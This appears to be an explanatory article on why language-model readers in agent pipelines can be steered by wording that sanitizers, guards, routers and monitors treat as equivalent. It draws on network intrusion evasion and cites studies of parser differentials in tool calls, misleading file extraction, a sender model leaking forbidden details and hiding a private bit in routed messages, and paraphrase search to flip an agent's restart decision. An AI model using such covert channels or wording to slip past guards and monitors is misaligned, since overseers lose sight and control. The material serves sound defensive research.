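# When messages judged equivalent still steer language model readers differently

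## How a filter and a language model can read the same message differently

A large language model assigns a probability to each way a text might continue. It works only from the text, so a change of wording can change its answer even when a person would consider the two wordings equivalent. This is mostly a nuisance in a conversation with one user, but it becomes a design problem when other software filters, sorts or rewrites messages before the model receives them, because such software usually works by ignoring differences in wording. A filter that treats two messages as the same will pass both, and the model may then act on only one. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this sensitivity. Some attribute most of it to measurement error, while others think a competent reader should respond to wording. More recent work has combined many small wording effects into strong control over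 a model's answers.

The setting is an *agent pipeline*, a chain of models and programs in which one component's output is the next one's input. An *agent* is a language model that can act, for instance by calling other programs. One model might summarise a customer's complaint, a program might send the summary to a department, and another model there might draft the refund. Builders add protective components to these pipelines, largely because of *prompt injection*, which is placing text in material a model reads in order to redirect what the model does. A *sanitizer* removes or rewrites suspect text before passing it on. A *guard* is a model or rule that scores a message or action and allows or blocks it. A *monitor* watches and can raise an alarm, but changes nothing. The *reader* is the language model that finally receives the message and answers it or acts on it.

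Messages between agents often have a part for programs and a part for models. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimal format with typed fields for the sender, the receiver and the kind of message (one of eight, such as "request" or "confirm"), plus a field for free text. A program can route the message using only the typed fields. The handbook's sample code then pastes the free text into the receiving agent's prompt, so the receiving model responds most directly to text that the routing program never examined.

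### Equivalence relative to a check

Two messages are the same only with respect to some check. Let *f* be a check that takes a message and returns a result: a route, a label, a parsed command. Messages *m* and *m'* are equivalent under *f* when *f* returns the same result for both, and the *equivalence class* of *m* is the set of all messages that share its result:

$$[m]_f = \{\, m' : f(m') = f(m) \,\}$$

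This definition doesn't refer to meaning, so a check that counted words would also sort messages into classes, though not useful ones. The reader is a different function, *g*, which takes the message and returns probabilities for the possible answers. Unless *g* receives only the output of *f*, getting the same result from *f* for two messages doesn't limit how much *g*'s probabilities for them can differ.

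*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, built for an experiment, that shows how large such a class can be. A model reads a synthetic incident record and writes three lines, with a fault domain, a severity and a short summary. A fixed parser reads the domain and severity, each with four possible values, and returns one of 16 routes or the word REJECT. The parser ignores the summary, so every message with the same domain and severity falls into one class.

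This example uses that layout, but everything else in it, including the numbers, is invented. A company's first agent turns server alerts into three-line messages. A second agent reads the raw text of each message, because it needs the summary to know what broke, and decides whether to restart the payments database at once or wait for an engineer. Three messages that arrive on different days all give the domain as "database" and the severity as 2, and their summaries report the same delay in copying data between servers. One is flat in tone, one calls for immediate action, and one is reassuring.

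The sanitizer scans for embedded instructions addressed to a model, finds none, and passes all three messages unchanged. The router parses each to the same route, which the guard allows because it is on the list of permitted routes. The monitor writes three identical lines to its log, and then the second agent reads the text.

| Summary | Parsed route | Probability of restart | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
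| Neutral | database, severity 2 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Urgent | database, severity 2 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Reassuring | database, severity 2 | 0.08 | −2.44 |

The last column holds the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

$$\ell_g(m) = \log \frac{P_g(\text{restart} \mid m)}{P_g(\text{wait} \mid m)}$$

The log-odds are log(0.20/0.80), or −1.39 with natural logarithms, for the neutral message and log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, for the urgent one. Zero means an even chance. The urgent wording raises the log-odds by about 2.0. Log-odds are more convenient than probabilities here because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. The same increase that takes one reader from 0.20 to 0.65 would take another from 0.98 only to about 0.997, and an observer who counted decisions would conclude that the wording had no effect on the second reader.

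The *steering range* is the gap in log-odds between the two most opposed wordings in one class:

$$R_{f,g}(m) = \max_{m' \in [m]_f} \ell_g(m') - \min_{m' \in [m]_f} \ell_g(m')$$

The range among the three messages in the table is 0.62 − (−2.44), or about 3.1. The full class contains every possible summary, so its range is at least 3.1. The term comes from *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026), which searches for prompts with high and low log-odds and subtracts the lowest value found from the highest. A better search could only widen this gap, so measured ranges are also lower bounds. The paper also points out that a large range need not change the model's usual answer if that answer is already nearly certain.

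A range depends on the pair, the check and the reader. Replacing the router's parser with one that also checks the summary's tone splits the class into three, each with a smaller range. Using a different model as the second agent changes the range but not the class.

Many guards are language models, so they can be readers too. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard that scored the safety of two ordinary refusals, which decline a request in much the same way. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. In log-odds, the scores are 3.89 and −0.36, a gap of more than 4.

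### How software decides that two texts are the same

The router compares messages by their parsed actions. Messages with the same parsed action always go to the same place, but the comparison ignores everything else they contain. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the sender's prompt forbade it to disclose certain administrative details, yet 18.8% of its ordinary messages stated at least one of them, and the parser ignored these along with the rest of the summary. The sender could also signal deliberately through messages with the same parsed action. When the researchers let it choose among 16 of its own ordinary responses, a second program recovered one private bit from the message in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy fell from 98.90% to 98.60%. A parser can also make the opposite error, returning REJECT for a message that would be clear to a person because it states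 its severity in a form the parser does not accept.

When there is nothing to parse, software often uses *embedding similarity* instead. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the software treats two texts as equivalent when the angle between their lists is small enough, measured as a cosine similarity above some threshold. Semantic caches store a model's past answers and use this test to return one, without running the model again, when a new question is close enough to an old one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Alibaba's cloud platforms all deploy such caches. The paper argues that if a stored question scores higher against a new question that needs a different answer than against one that needs the same answer, any threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one. Such cases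 are common because an added condition can change the correct answer while barely changing the embedding. A better way of comparing the two lists won't always help, since the embedding may already have discarded the detail that mattered.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports a test in which a model replaced the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers with a false one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. For example, Alfred Wallace replaced Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. A general-purpose encoder gave these contradictory pairs a mean similarity of 0.91, but gave a mean of only 0.36 to pairs that agreed but differed in form, such as "Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. A threshold low enough to accept the typical agreeing pair in that test would also accept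 the typical contradiction.

*Two-way entailment* is a stricter test, in which each text must follow from the other. Small models trained on labelled sentence pairs can estimate this, though they catch contradictions better than they handle extra detail. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the pairs averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that adds the year of publication give the same answer to who wrote the book, but the name alone does not entail the year. The researchers also trained an encoder that takes the question as part of its input, which raised the score for those pairs to 0.80 and lowered the score for the Darwin and Wallace pairs to 0.45. A check can therefore improve a good deal when it is given the question that the two texts are supposed to answer, but messages between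 agents often come without one.

Entailment models also merge texts they should keep apart. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 answer pairs that a small entailment model had merged and found that 16 of the merges (8%) were clearly wrong. Grouping texts by pairwise verdicts adds another problem. A parser produces true equivalence classes because every message has exactly one parse, but pairwise verdicts may not, since A can match B and B can match C while A and C fail to match. *VISTA* (2026), an auditing method for models that process images and text, chains the matches, so A, B and C land in one class even if the direct comparison of A with C came back negative. With chaining, one wrong merge can join two large groups.

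The remaining method is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos used such a judge to clean up the paraphrases they trained guards on, and they reported its errors in unusual detail. The judge was Qwen 1.5, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted pairs rated 4 or above as equivalent. The published rates imply that there were 338 such pairs. *Precision* is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are correct, and *recall* is the share of equivalent pairs that it finds.

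At the default setting, the judge had 64.12% precision and 57.10% recall. It found 193 of the 338 equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 108 others. Accepting a "yes" only when the model assigns it a high probability can give cleaner data. With a threshold of 0.98, Pinneri and Louizos measured 91.67% precision and 6.51% recall. The judge accepted 24 pairs, 22 of them correctly, and missed 316 equivalent pairs. Its overall accuracy at that setting was 76.94%, compared with 75.5% for a program that always answers "no".

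That tradeoff is defensible for training data, as the two argue, because a false paraphrase teaches the guard something wrong, while a missed one only shrinks the data set. It would work badly for a sanitizer that had to confirm that each rewritten message kept its meaning, because the sanitizer would throw out about fifteen good rewrites for every one it kept. The figures come from one small, now old model, and some of the misses are arguable because a rating of 4 allows for minor differences. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) checked paraphrases more carefully, using human annotators, an entailment filter and language-model judges. In its stricter settings, it kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini and a second, newer model both accepted it.

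Human judgement is the usual standard for all of these methods, and none matches it closely. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's groupings with those produced by an entailment model, a language model and embeddings. Depending on the measure, the three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a perfect judge would put the neutral and the urgent message from the incident example in one class, because Pinneri and Louizos instructed their judge to decide whether two sentences express the same meaning "regardless of style". Better checks reduce wrong merges but do not narrow the steering range among correctly merged messages, because that range depends on the reader. An experimenter who reports that a model changed its answer when only the wording changed has to distinguish wrong merges from steering.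 If 8% of the pairs in the experiment differ in substance, some of the changed answers are correct responses to that difference.

### The precedent in network security

Security engineers met a version of this problem in the 1990s. A network intrusion detection system copies the packets travelling to a computer and searches them for signs of attack. It has to predict, from outside, what the receiving computer will do with those packets. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed two ways this prediction can fail. In an *insertion* attack, the attacker exploits the detector's acceptance of packets that the receiving computer discards, so the detector analyzes material the target never processed. In an *evasion* attack, packets get past the detector because it handles them differently from the receiving computer. They tested four of the most popular commercial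 detectors, and all four were vulnerable to both attacks.

Three years later, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, presented a remedy called a *traffic normalizer*, which sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites it so that it can be read only one way. *Network Intrusion Detection* traces the ambiguity to detectors that implement a protocol incompletely, to receiving computers that resolve unclear cases in different ways, and to uncertainty about whether a packet will arrive at all. More careful programming fixes only the first problem, because the other two depend on facts about the receiving computer and the network that the detector cannot find in the packets. Raising an alarm at every ambiguous packet also fails, because much harmless traffic is odd. The researchers worked through the protocols systematically and found more than 70 normalizations.

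Some traffic is legal but ambiguous to the detector, and normalizing it takes away functions that honest users use. *Network Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a counter in each packet that limits how many network hops it may travel. Setting the counter high removes the doubt about whether the packet will arrive, but it also breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low values. The researchers let each site decide whether to make this change.

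The same fault has now been found in software around language models. An agent acts by writing a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a program and its arguments. A guard parses the call and approves it, then an executor parses it again and runs it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, gave identical bytes to 17 configurations of parsers and validators. The data format leaves some choices open, and most pairs disagreed on some inputs. When the guard and executor disagree, the guard can approve one call while the executor runs another, and the log then records the one that never ran. Each program behaves as documented, so testing either alone doesn't reveal the fault. Their remedy is to parse the call once, keep only the fields that the approved format declares, and give the executor the parsed result instead of the original bytes. This stopped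 all 7,412 inputs they crafted to cause a disagreement.

A program and a person can also read the same Office document differently. The person opens the file in Word or Excel, while the model usually receives text extracted by another program. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten widely used extractors and found 31 places in the file format where the output of at least one extractor differed from what a person sees. In 19 the extractor picked up content that is invisible on screen, and in 12 it dropped visible content. Li then tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with files that exploited these differences but contained no hidden instructions. The files misled all eight systems at least once. Li proposes a defence that reconstructs the on-screen view from the format's published specification.

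Both of these remedies rest on a written standard or on program code that someone can inspect. An engineer who knows how the receiving computer treats a malformed packet can predict the outcome and write a rule for it, and the list of rules is long but finite. No specification lists which differences in wording should leave a language model's answer unchanged. A developer can find out only by measuring, and has to measure again when the model changes.

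With a language model, the disagreement also becomes a matter of degree. A computer either accepts a packet or drops it, so one trial shows which it does. In the incident example, the second agent could take either action after reading either the neutral or the urgent message. If each message is sent once, the agent will take the same action both times in 41% of such tests, so someone who tested the pipeline that way could easily conclude that wording made no difference. A monitor would also have nothing obviously odd to flag, since every message a person or a model writes has some tone.

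Parsing a message once and passing on only the result works well for tool calls, and it works here too if the reader doesn't need the original text. Pandey and colleagues' router needs only two fields, so a canonical form, one fixed text for each route, would serve it as well as the full message. They exclude receivers that need free text from their guarantee. The second agent in the incident example is one of these receivers, because it needs the summary to identify what broke.

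## The view that sensitivity to wording is mostly measurement error and is shrinking

Early studies of prompt wording found effects large enough to undermine published comparisons between models. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only the capital letters, spacing or list markers in a prompt changed scores widely on multiple-choice and classification tasks, whatever the size of the model. Later researchers asked how much of this came from the models and how much from the scoring. One answer is that the models mostly gave the same answers despite the changes in wording, but the scoring failed to detect this, and that the remaining sensitivity is shrinking as models improve. The claims about scoring and declining sensitivity need separate evidence, because a bad scoring method can exaggerate a real effect that persists in the next generation of models.

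### How scoring creates apparent sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with twelve prompt templates. The templates, which are the text around a question, differed in how they worded the instruction, labelled the options and asked for a reply. The researchers scored the replies with the usual automatic methods, and then again with a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

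*Log-likelihood scoring*, the usual method for multiple choice, looks up the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and takes the highest, without having the model write a reply. In *rigid matching*, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a fixed pattern, such as a single letter. Both methods can mark a model wrong even when it can identify the correct answer. In this invented example, the question asks which organ pumps blood, and the options are A (lungs) and B (heart).

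| Template | Probability of starting with "A" | Probability of starting with "B" | Reply if the model writes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with one letter | 0.03 | 0.90 | "B" |
| Answer the question below | 0.004 | 0.002 | "The heart pumps blood, so B." |

With the second template, the model nearly always starts a sentence, so both letters are improbable, and "A" is the more probable of the two only because it is also an English word that can start a sentence. Log-likelihood scoring therefore marks the model wrong. A program that accepts only a bare letter also marks it wrong, because the reply is a sentence. A judge that reads the reply marks it right under both templates.

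Gemma-2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90 by log-likelihood on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 by log-likelihood but 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between rankings under two templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The mathematics benchmark serves as a control because its rule-based checker already recognises equivalent expressions. There the correlation was 0.96 with either method, so the problem is rigid scoring, which a well-written program can avoid.

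In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the framing of the evaluation prompt affected all 14 judges they tested, with some model families leaning towards agreement and others towards rejection. Framing probably matters less when the judge is given the correct answer. Hua and colleagues also repeated the ARC scoring with a judge from another company and got nearly identical figures, and human annotators closely agreed with the judge.

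Those annotations contain the best evidence against reading the result too broadly. For each benchmark, the annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the questions, so on the other 7 its correctness depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correctness depended on the template for 24 of the 50. Over all six benchmarks, the share that changed was 27%. Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence of stability. They are right about benchmark scores, because a template that loses some questions gains others and the total hardly moves. Accuracy can therefore have a standard deviation of only half a point while the result changes on one question in seven. In a pipeline, these changes matter because gains on some messages do not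 make up for losses on others.

### Changes of format and changes of substance

In the heart example, the reply changes form but keeps its content. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured changes in form and content separately. They had eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to return the category and supporting quotations in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The researchers wrote one base prompt and three paraphrases with identical requirements, and ran each prompt three times. The figures below are for the two models with the sharpest contrast.

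| Model and prompt | Replies containing valid JSON | Same category as under the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 98.6% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 94.7% | |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 1 | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 2 | 27.8% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, paraphrase 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% |

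Under strict scoring, two of the three paraphrases would appear to ruin Qwen's performance, even though the category changed on only about 5% of items. Some of those changes are chance. Qwen gave the same category in all three runs of the base prompt on 97.7% of items, so any two runs disagreed on about 2%, and rewording accounts for perhaps 3 or 4 percentage points. Based on Llama's figures, two runs of the same prompt would have disagreed on 8 to 12% of items, which is as many as changed under paraphrases 2 and 3, so only paraphrase 1 clearly changed more categories than rerunning the prompt did.

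Sorting news into four categories is easy, and rewording may change the substance of answers more on harder tasks. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models on 150 requests of four types, each with five rewordings. When the original asked for a bare label, only about 22% of the replies to reworded versions contained the correct label anywhere, even though the search ignored any surrounding prose. The other 78% or so contained none of the permitted labels. This doesn't show how often rewording changed the models' choice of label, since a paragraph can imply a label without containing the word.

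How much a change of format matters depends on what reads the reply. For a person who wants to know the category, malformed JSON is only a nuisance, and a scorer that fails the reply is making an error. In an agent pipeline, though, the next component is often a program as strict as the scorer. If the second agent in the incident example must return "restart" or "wait" and a rewording leads it to write a paragraph instead, no restart happens. Builders can largely prevent this by forcing the output to fit a fixed schema, so it is a weak form of influence. It is still a real effect on the system, and people who hold the measurement view tend to dismiss it.

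### Rewording compared with repetition

Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and an experiment without repeated runs will count this variation as sensitivity to wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) checked for it in a study of social stereotypes. The study used five equivalent questions to ask eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with each of 200 statements. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

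A model has more chances to change its answer across five wordings than across a few repeats, so Gan and colleagues compared sets of three wordings with three identical calls on a subset of 320 combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with the same wording. More than half of the apparent sensitivity therefore occurred without any rewording, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

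The noise differs widely between models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a test in which models, acting as simulated respondents, answered two survey items on vaccines in ten runs of an identical prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one item and 0.77 on the other. The same rate of changed answers after a rewording would therefore be strong evidence of a wording effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but weak evidence in GPT-5.4-mini.

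### Rewording the questions themselves

The main challenge to the measurement view comes from *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), in which Kostić, Fallon and colleagues reworded the content rather than the template that Hua and colleagues had varied. They tested 23 models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (free-form clinical questions). One procedure had a Llama model replace words with synonyms. The other parsed each sentence, picked a change that its grammar allowed, such as active to passive, and had the same model make it without changing the vocabulary.

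| Benchmark | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, syntax | Ranking agreement, synonyms | Ranking agreement, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The ranking columns show Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means roughly 16 pairs changed order. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym changes, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th after the syntactic ones.

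The MMLU figure for synonyms is the most striking and probably the least trustworthy. In the example that Kostić and colleagues print, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, but the rewriting model changed it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", despite instructions to preserve specialist terms. A psychology student would find the new version harder too. If the whole test has become harder, every capable model should lose a similar amount and the ranking should stay the same. Most of the stronger models did lose 8 to 10 points, and the ranking hardly moved.

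Automatic paraphrases are often faulty. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators checked paraphrases from ten combinations of rewording type and model, and the share they judged valid ranged from 33% to 92% depending on the combination. They rejected some for sounding unrealistic, so not all the invalid paraphrases changed the meaning.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, because benchmark questions circulate online and a model may have seen the original wording in training. Navarro Carranza, in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models lost accuracy on paraphrased ARC questions, and connects this to contamination of the training data. A drop caused by contamination shows that the original score was too high, but it is little evidence of how the model would treat two messages it has never seen.

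These objections apply less to the SQuAD results, because the rewriting model was not allowed to change the answer in the passage. Part of the drop still comes from the scoring. With synonym changes, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points by exact match, 3.5 by word overlap and 1.6 on a measure that gives partial credit for a paraphrased answer. The remaining losses, a small one on SQuAD and one of under 2 points on MMLU from the syntactic changes, are real but far smaller than the swings that Sclar and colleagues reported.

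### Opinions and yes/no questions

An opinion question has no correct answer, so neither memorisation nor a harder test can explain why a model's answer changes between paraphrases. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 questions with five paraphrases each and had five models answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their own majority answer about 90% of the time. With five paraphrases, that average could mean the answer changed on anywhere from 17% to half of the questions, depending on whether the exceptions were concentrated in a few questions or spread across many.

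Raw consistency is also misleadingly high for a model that says "Yes" to nearly everything. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore computed Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, between the answers to the original questions and to the paraphrases. It was between 0.64 and 0.67 for those three models and 0.31 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. One author checked that the paraphrases were equivalent, but the published sample includes one that is not strictly so. The original question asks whether higher education should be free to students, and the paraphrase asks about support for publicly funded college for all citizens. Someone who favours public subsidy with modest fees could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

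Yes/no questions allow tighter control, though the results seem to conflict. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) compared synonyms, antonyms and two strengths of agreement-seeking phrases. Many models answered "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms made answers especially inconsistent. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

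Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers a way to reconcile them. A "yes" is at once a word, a position in the printed list of options and a verdict, and any of these may attract a model. Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, about 1.35 million trials in all, while varying these factors independently. The basic unit is a pair of questions, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" the same course of action. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model's answer favours the course under each question, then

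$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where *z* estimates the model's actual stance and *b* the pull of the answer word. Suppose a model says no to "do you approve?" 70% of the time and no to "do you oppose?" 80% of the time. Then *p*₊ is 0.30 and *p*₋ is 0.80, so *z* is 0.10 and *b* is −0.50. The model is nearly neutral about the action and strongly drawn to the word "no". An auditor who asked only one of the questions would record a firm opinion, and which opinion would depend on the question.

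Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias in the study, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word, −0.21 from the position, and almost nothing from the verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 was biased towards "yes" instead. Since the bias can go in either direction within one model family, it is less surprising that both Braun, and Takayama and colleagues, who used different models and questions, found opposite tendencies.

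Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words instead of choosing from options, and had a separate model classify it. The resulting stances correlated at a median of 0.87 with stances from numerical ratings. This is good evidence that the models had fairly stable judgments and that the answer format had distorted them, as the measurement-error view claims. But the experiment changed only the answer format, not the story of each dilemma, so it can't show what a more urgent or more reassuring account of the same facts would do.

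### Whether sensitivity is shrinking

The evidence that newer or larger models are steadier comes mostly from ordinary questions. The kappa scores above roughly double between the older and newer models. *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on eight formats, which differed only in two spaces and the capital letters in labels such as "Question:", and counted how often a model failed to give the same answer in all eight. On commonsense questions without worked examples, the rate was 10% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 4% for the 70-billion version. GPT-4o ranged from 0 to 13% across four benchmarks and several ways of prompting. Three people also took a true-or-false test in all eight formats. Two were inconsistent on 0 and 1.3% of questions. The third was inconsistent on 16.3%, but the rate was higher, at 23.8%, when the format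 stayed the same.

Other results show no such trend. In Huang's study, every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and the models' biases did not follow the order of their release dates or sizes. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newest models, looked nearly unbiased (−0.08) in the usual comparison of opposite questions when it ran without reasoning. Once Huang had balanced the words, labels and positions, it had the strongest bias towards an affirmative verdict of any model (0.42). *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that in 103 of 106 models a question ending in "maybe?" drew more agreement than one ending in "right?", by 27.3 points on average, and that the gap appears in both old and new models. A tentative ending is evidence about the speaker, so responding to it is not necessarily an error.

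Kostić and colleagues found that when they replaced words with synonyms, larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU correlation is partly a floor effect. The smallest model scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

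Floors and ceilings complicate any claim about a trend, including the favourable ones. Huang models the probability of favouring a course as

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities, θ is the strength of the model's stance, *m* is its susceptibility to the framing and *s* is how gradually it moves from no to yes. The gap in log-odds between the two framings is 2*m*/*s*, whatever the stance. A model with a strong stance can therefore be as susceptible as an undecided one and still almost never change its answer.

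Newer models are more certain of their answers to most benchmark questions, so their answers would change less often even if *m* had not fallen. Kang and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where more confident answers were more consistent across formats, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.67 in 13 of 17 settings. A falling rate of changed answers benefits anyone who asks such questions, but it is weak evidence about close decisions, such as whether to restart a database on incomplete information.

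### What happens inside the model

Equivalent prompts can produce different internal states in a model, which suggests that sensitivity to wording is not purely an artefact of scoring. Kang and colleagues examined the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. In the last layer, the prompts formed separate clusters by format, and a simple classifier could identify the format with over 99% accuracy. The more two formats differed, the further apart their hidden states were (correlations of 0.64 to 0.92 in the most predictive layer), and the further apart the states were, the less often the answers agreed (−0.31 to −0.64). Both relationships were strongest in the middle layers.

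These are correlations, and a model could encode the format without using it to answer. Kang and colleagues also trained the model on all eight formats, which helped with those formats. On 32 new ones, inconsistency rose from 18% to 21%, although accuracy also rose, from 76% to 92%. The model had apparently learned the formats it was trained on but not how to ignore format in general.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach the question mathematically. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, Δ*h* the difference between them, and π(*y*) the probability of the correct next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line, and here it gives

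$$\Delta \log \pi(y) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h$$

The gradient ∇ describes how fast the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

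Two prompts are guaranteed to have nearly the same log-probability only if the right-hand side of the bound is close to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing to about 70, and the bound grew with it. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. When they forced Δ*h* to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. Among small edits, typing errors moved the hidden state the most and paraphrases the least.

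The contrast with the image classifier is hard to interpret because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring. Two such vectors can never be more than 2 apart, so the distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the growth may only mean that the vectors get longer in later layers. A straight-line approximation is also doubtful over so large a distance, and none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters. Liu and Chu bound the log-probability of the next token, which log-likelihood scoring also uses, so their finding that templates usually affect it more than questions do may partly reflect the same problem as the heart example. Log-odds between two answers are less exposed to this problem, because a template that makes both answers less likely by the same factor does not change their ratio.

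Still, the inequality explains how average effects can be small while larger ones remain possible. The change in log-probability reaches the bound only if Δ*h* points in the same direction as the gradient. Two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a random displacement would reach about 2% of the bound. This figure is only a guide, because real paraphrases do not move the hidden state at random. But someone who chooses a wording for its effect is in practice looking for displacements that line up with the gradient.

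### Averages and the worst wording

A researcher who wants a reliable score can remove most of this error by averaging over many prompts. Gan and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 200 responses per model. With a single template, the score differed from the score on their full set of 360 templates by 10.6 points on average. With the responses spread at random over templates and statements, it differed by 1.9 points. The templates also varied the task and the role assigned to the model, so wording accounts for only part of the improvement.

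Averaging over paraphrases does not help the recipient of a single message whose sender chose the wording. Suppose, in the incident example, that the second agent's log-odds of restarting the database are normally distributed across paraphrases of the neutral message, with a mean of −1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (all invented). About one random paraphrase in 370 would make a restart more likely than not. A test of twelve paraphrases would almost certainly find none that did, and it would be correct to conclude that paraphrasing hardly matters on average. But a sender who could try 1,000 paraphrases and keep the best would have a 93% chance of finding one that made a restart more likely than not, even without a method for improving on earlier attempts.

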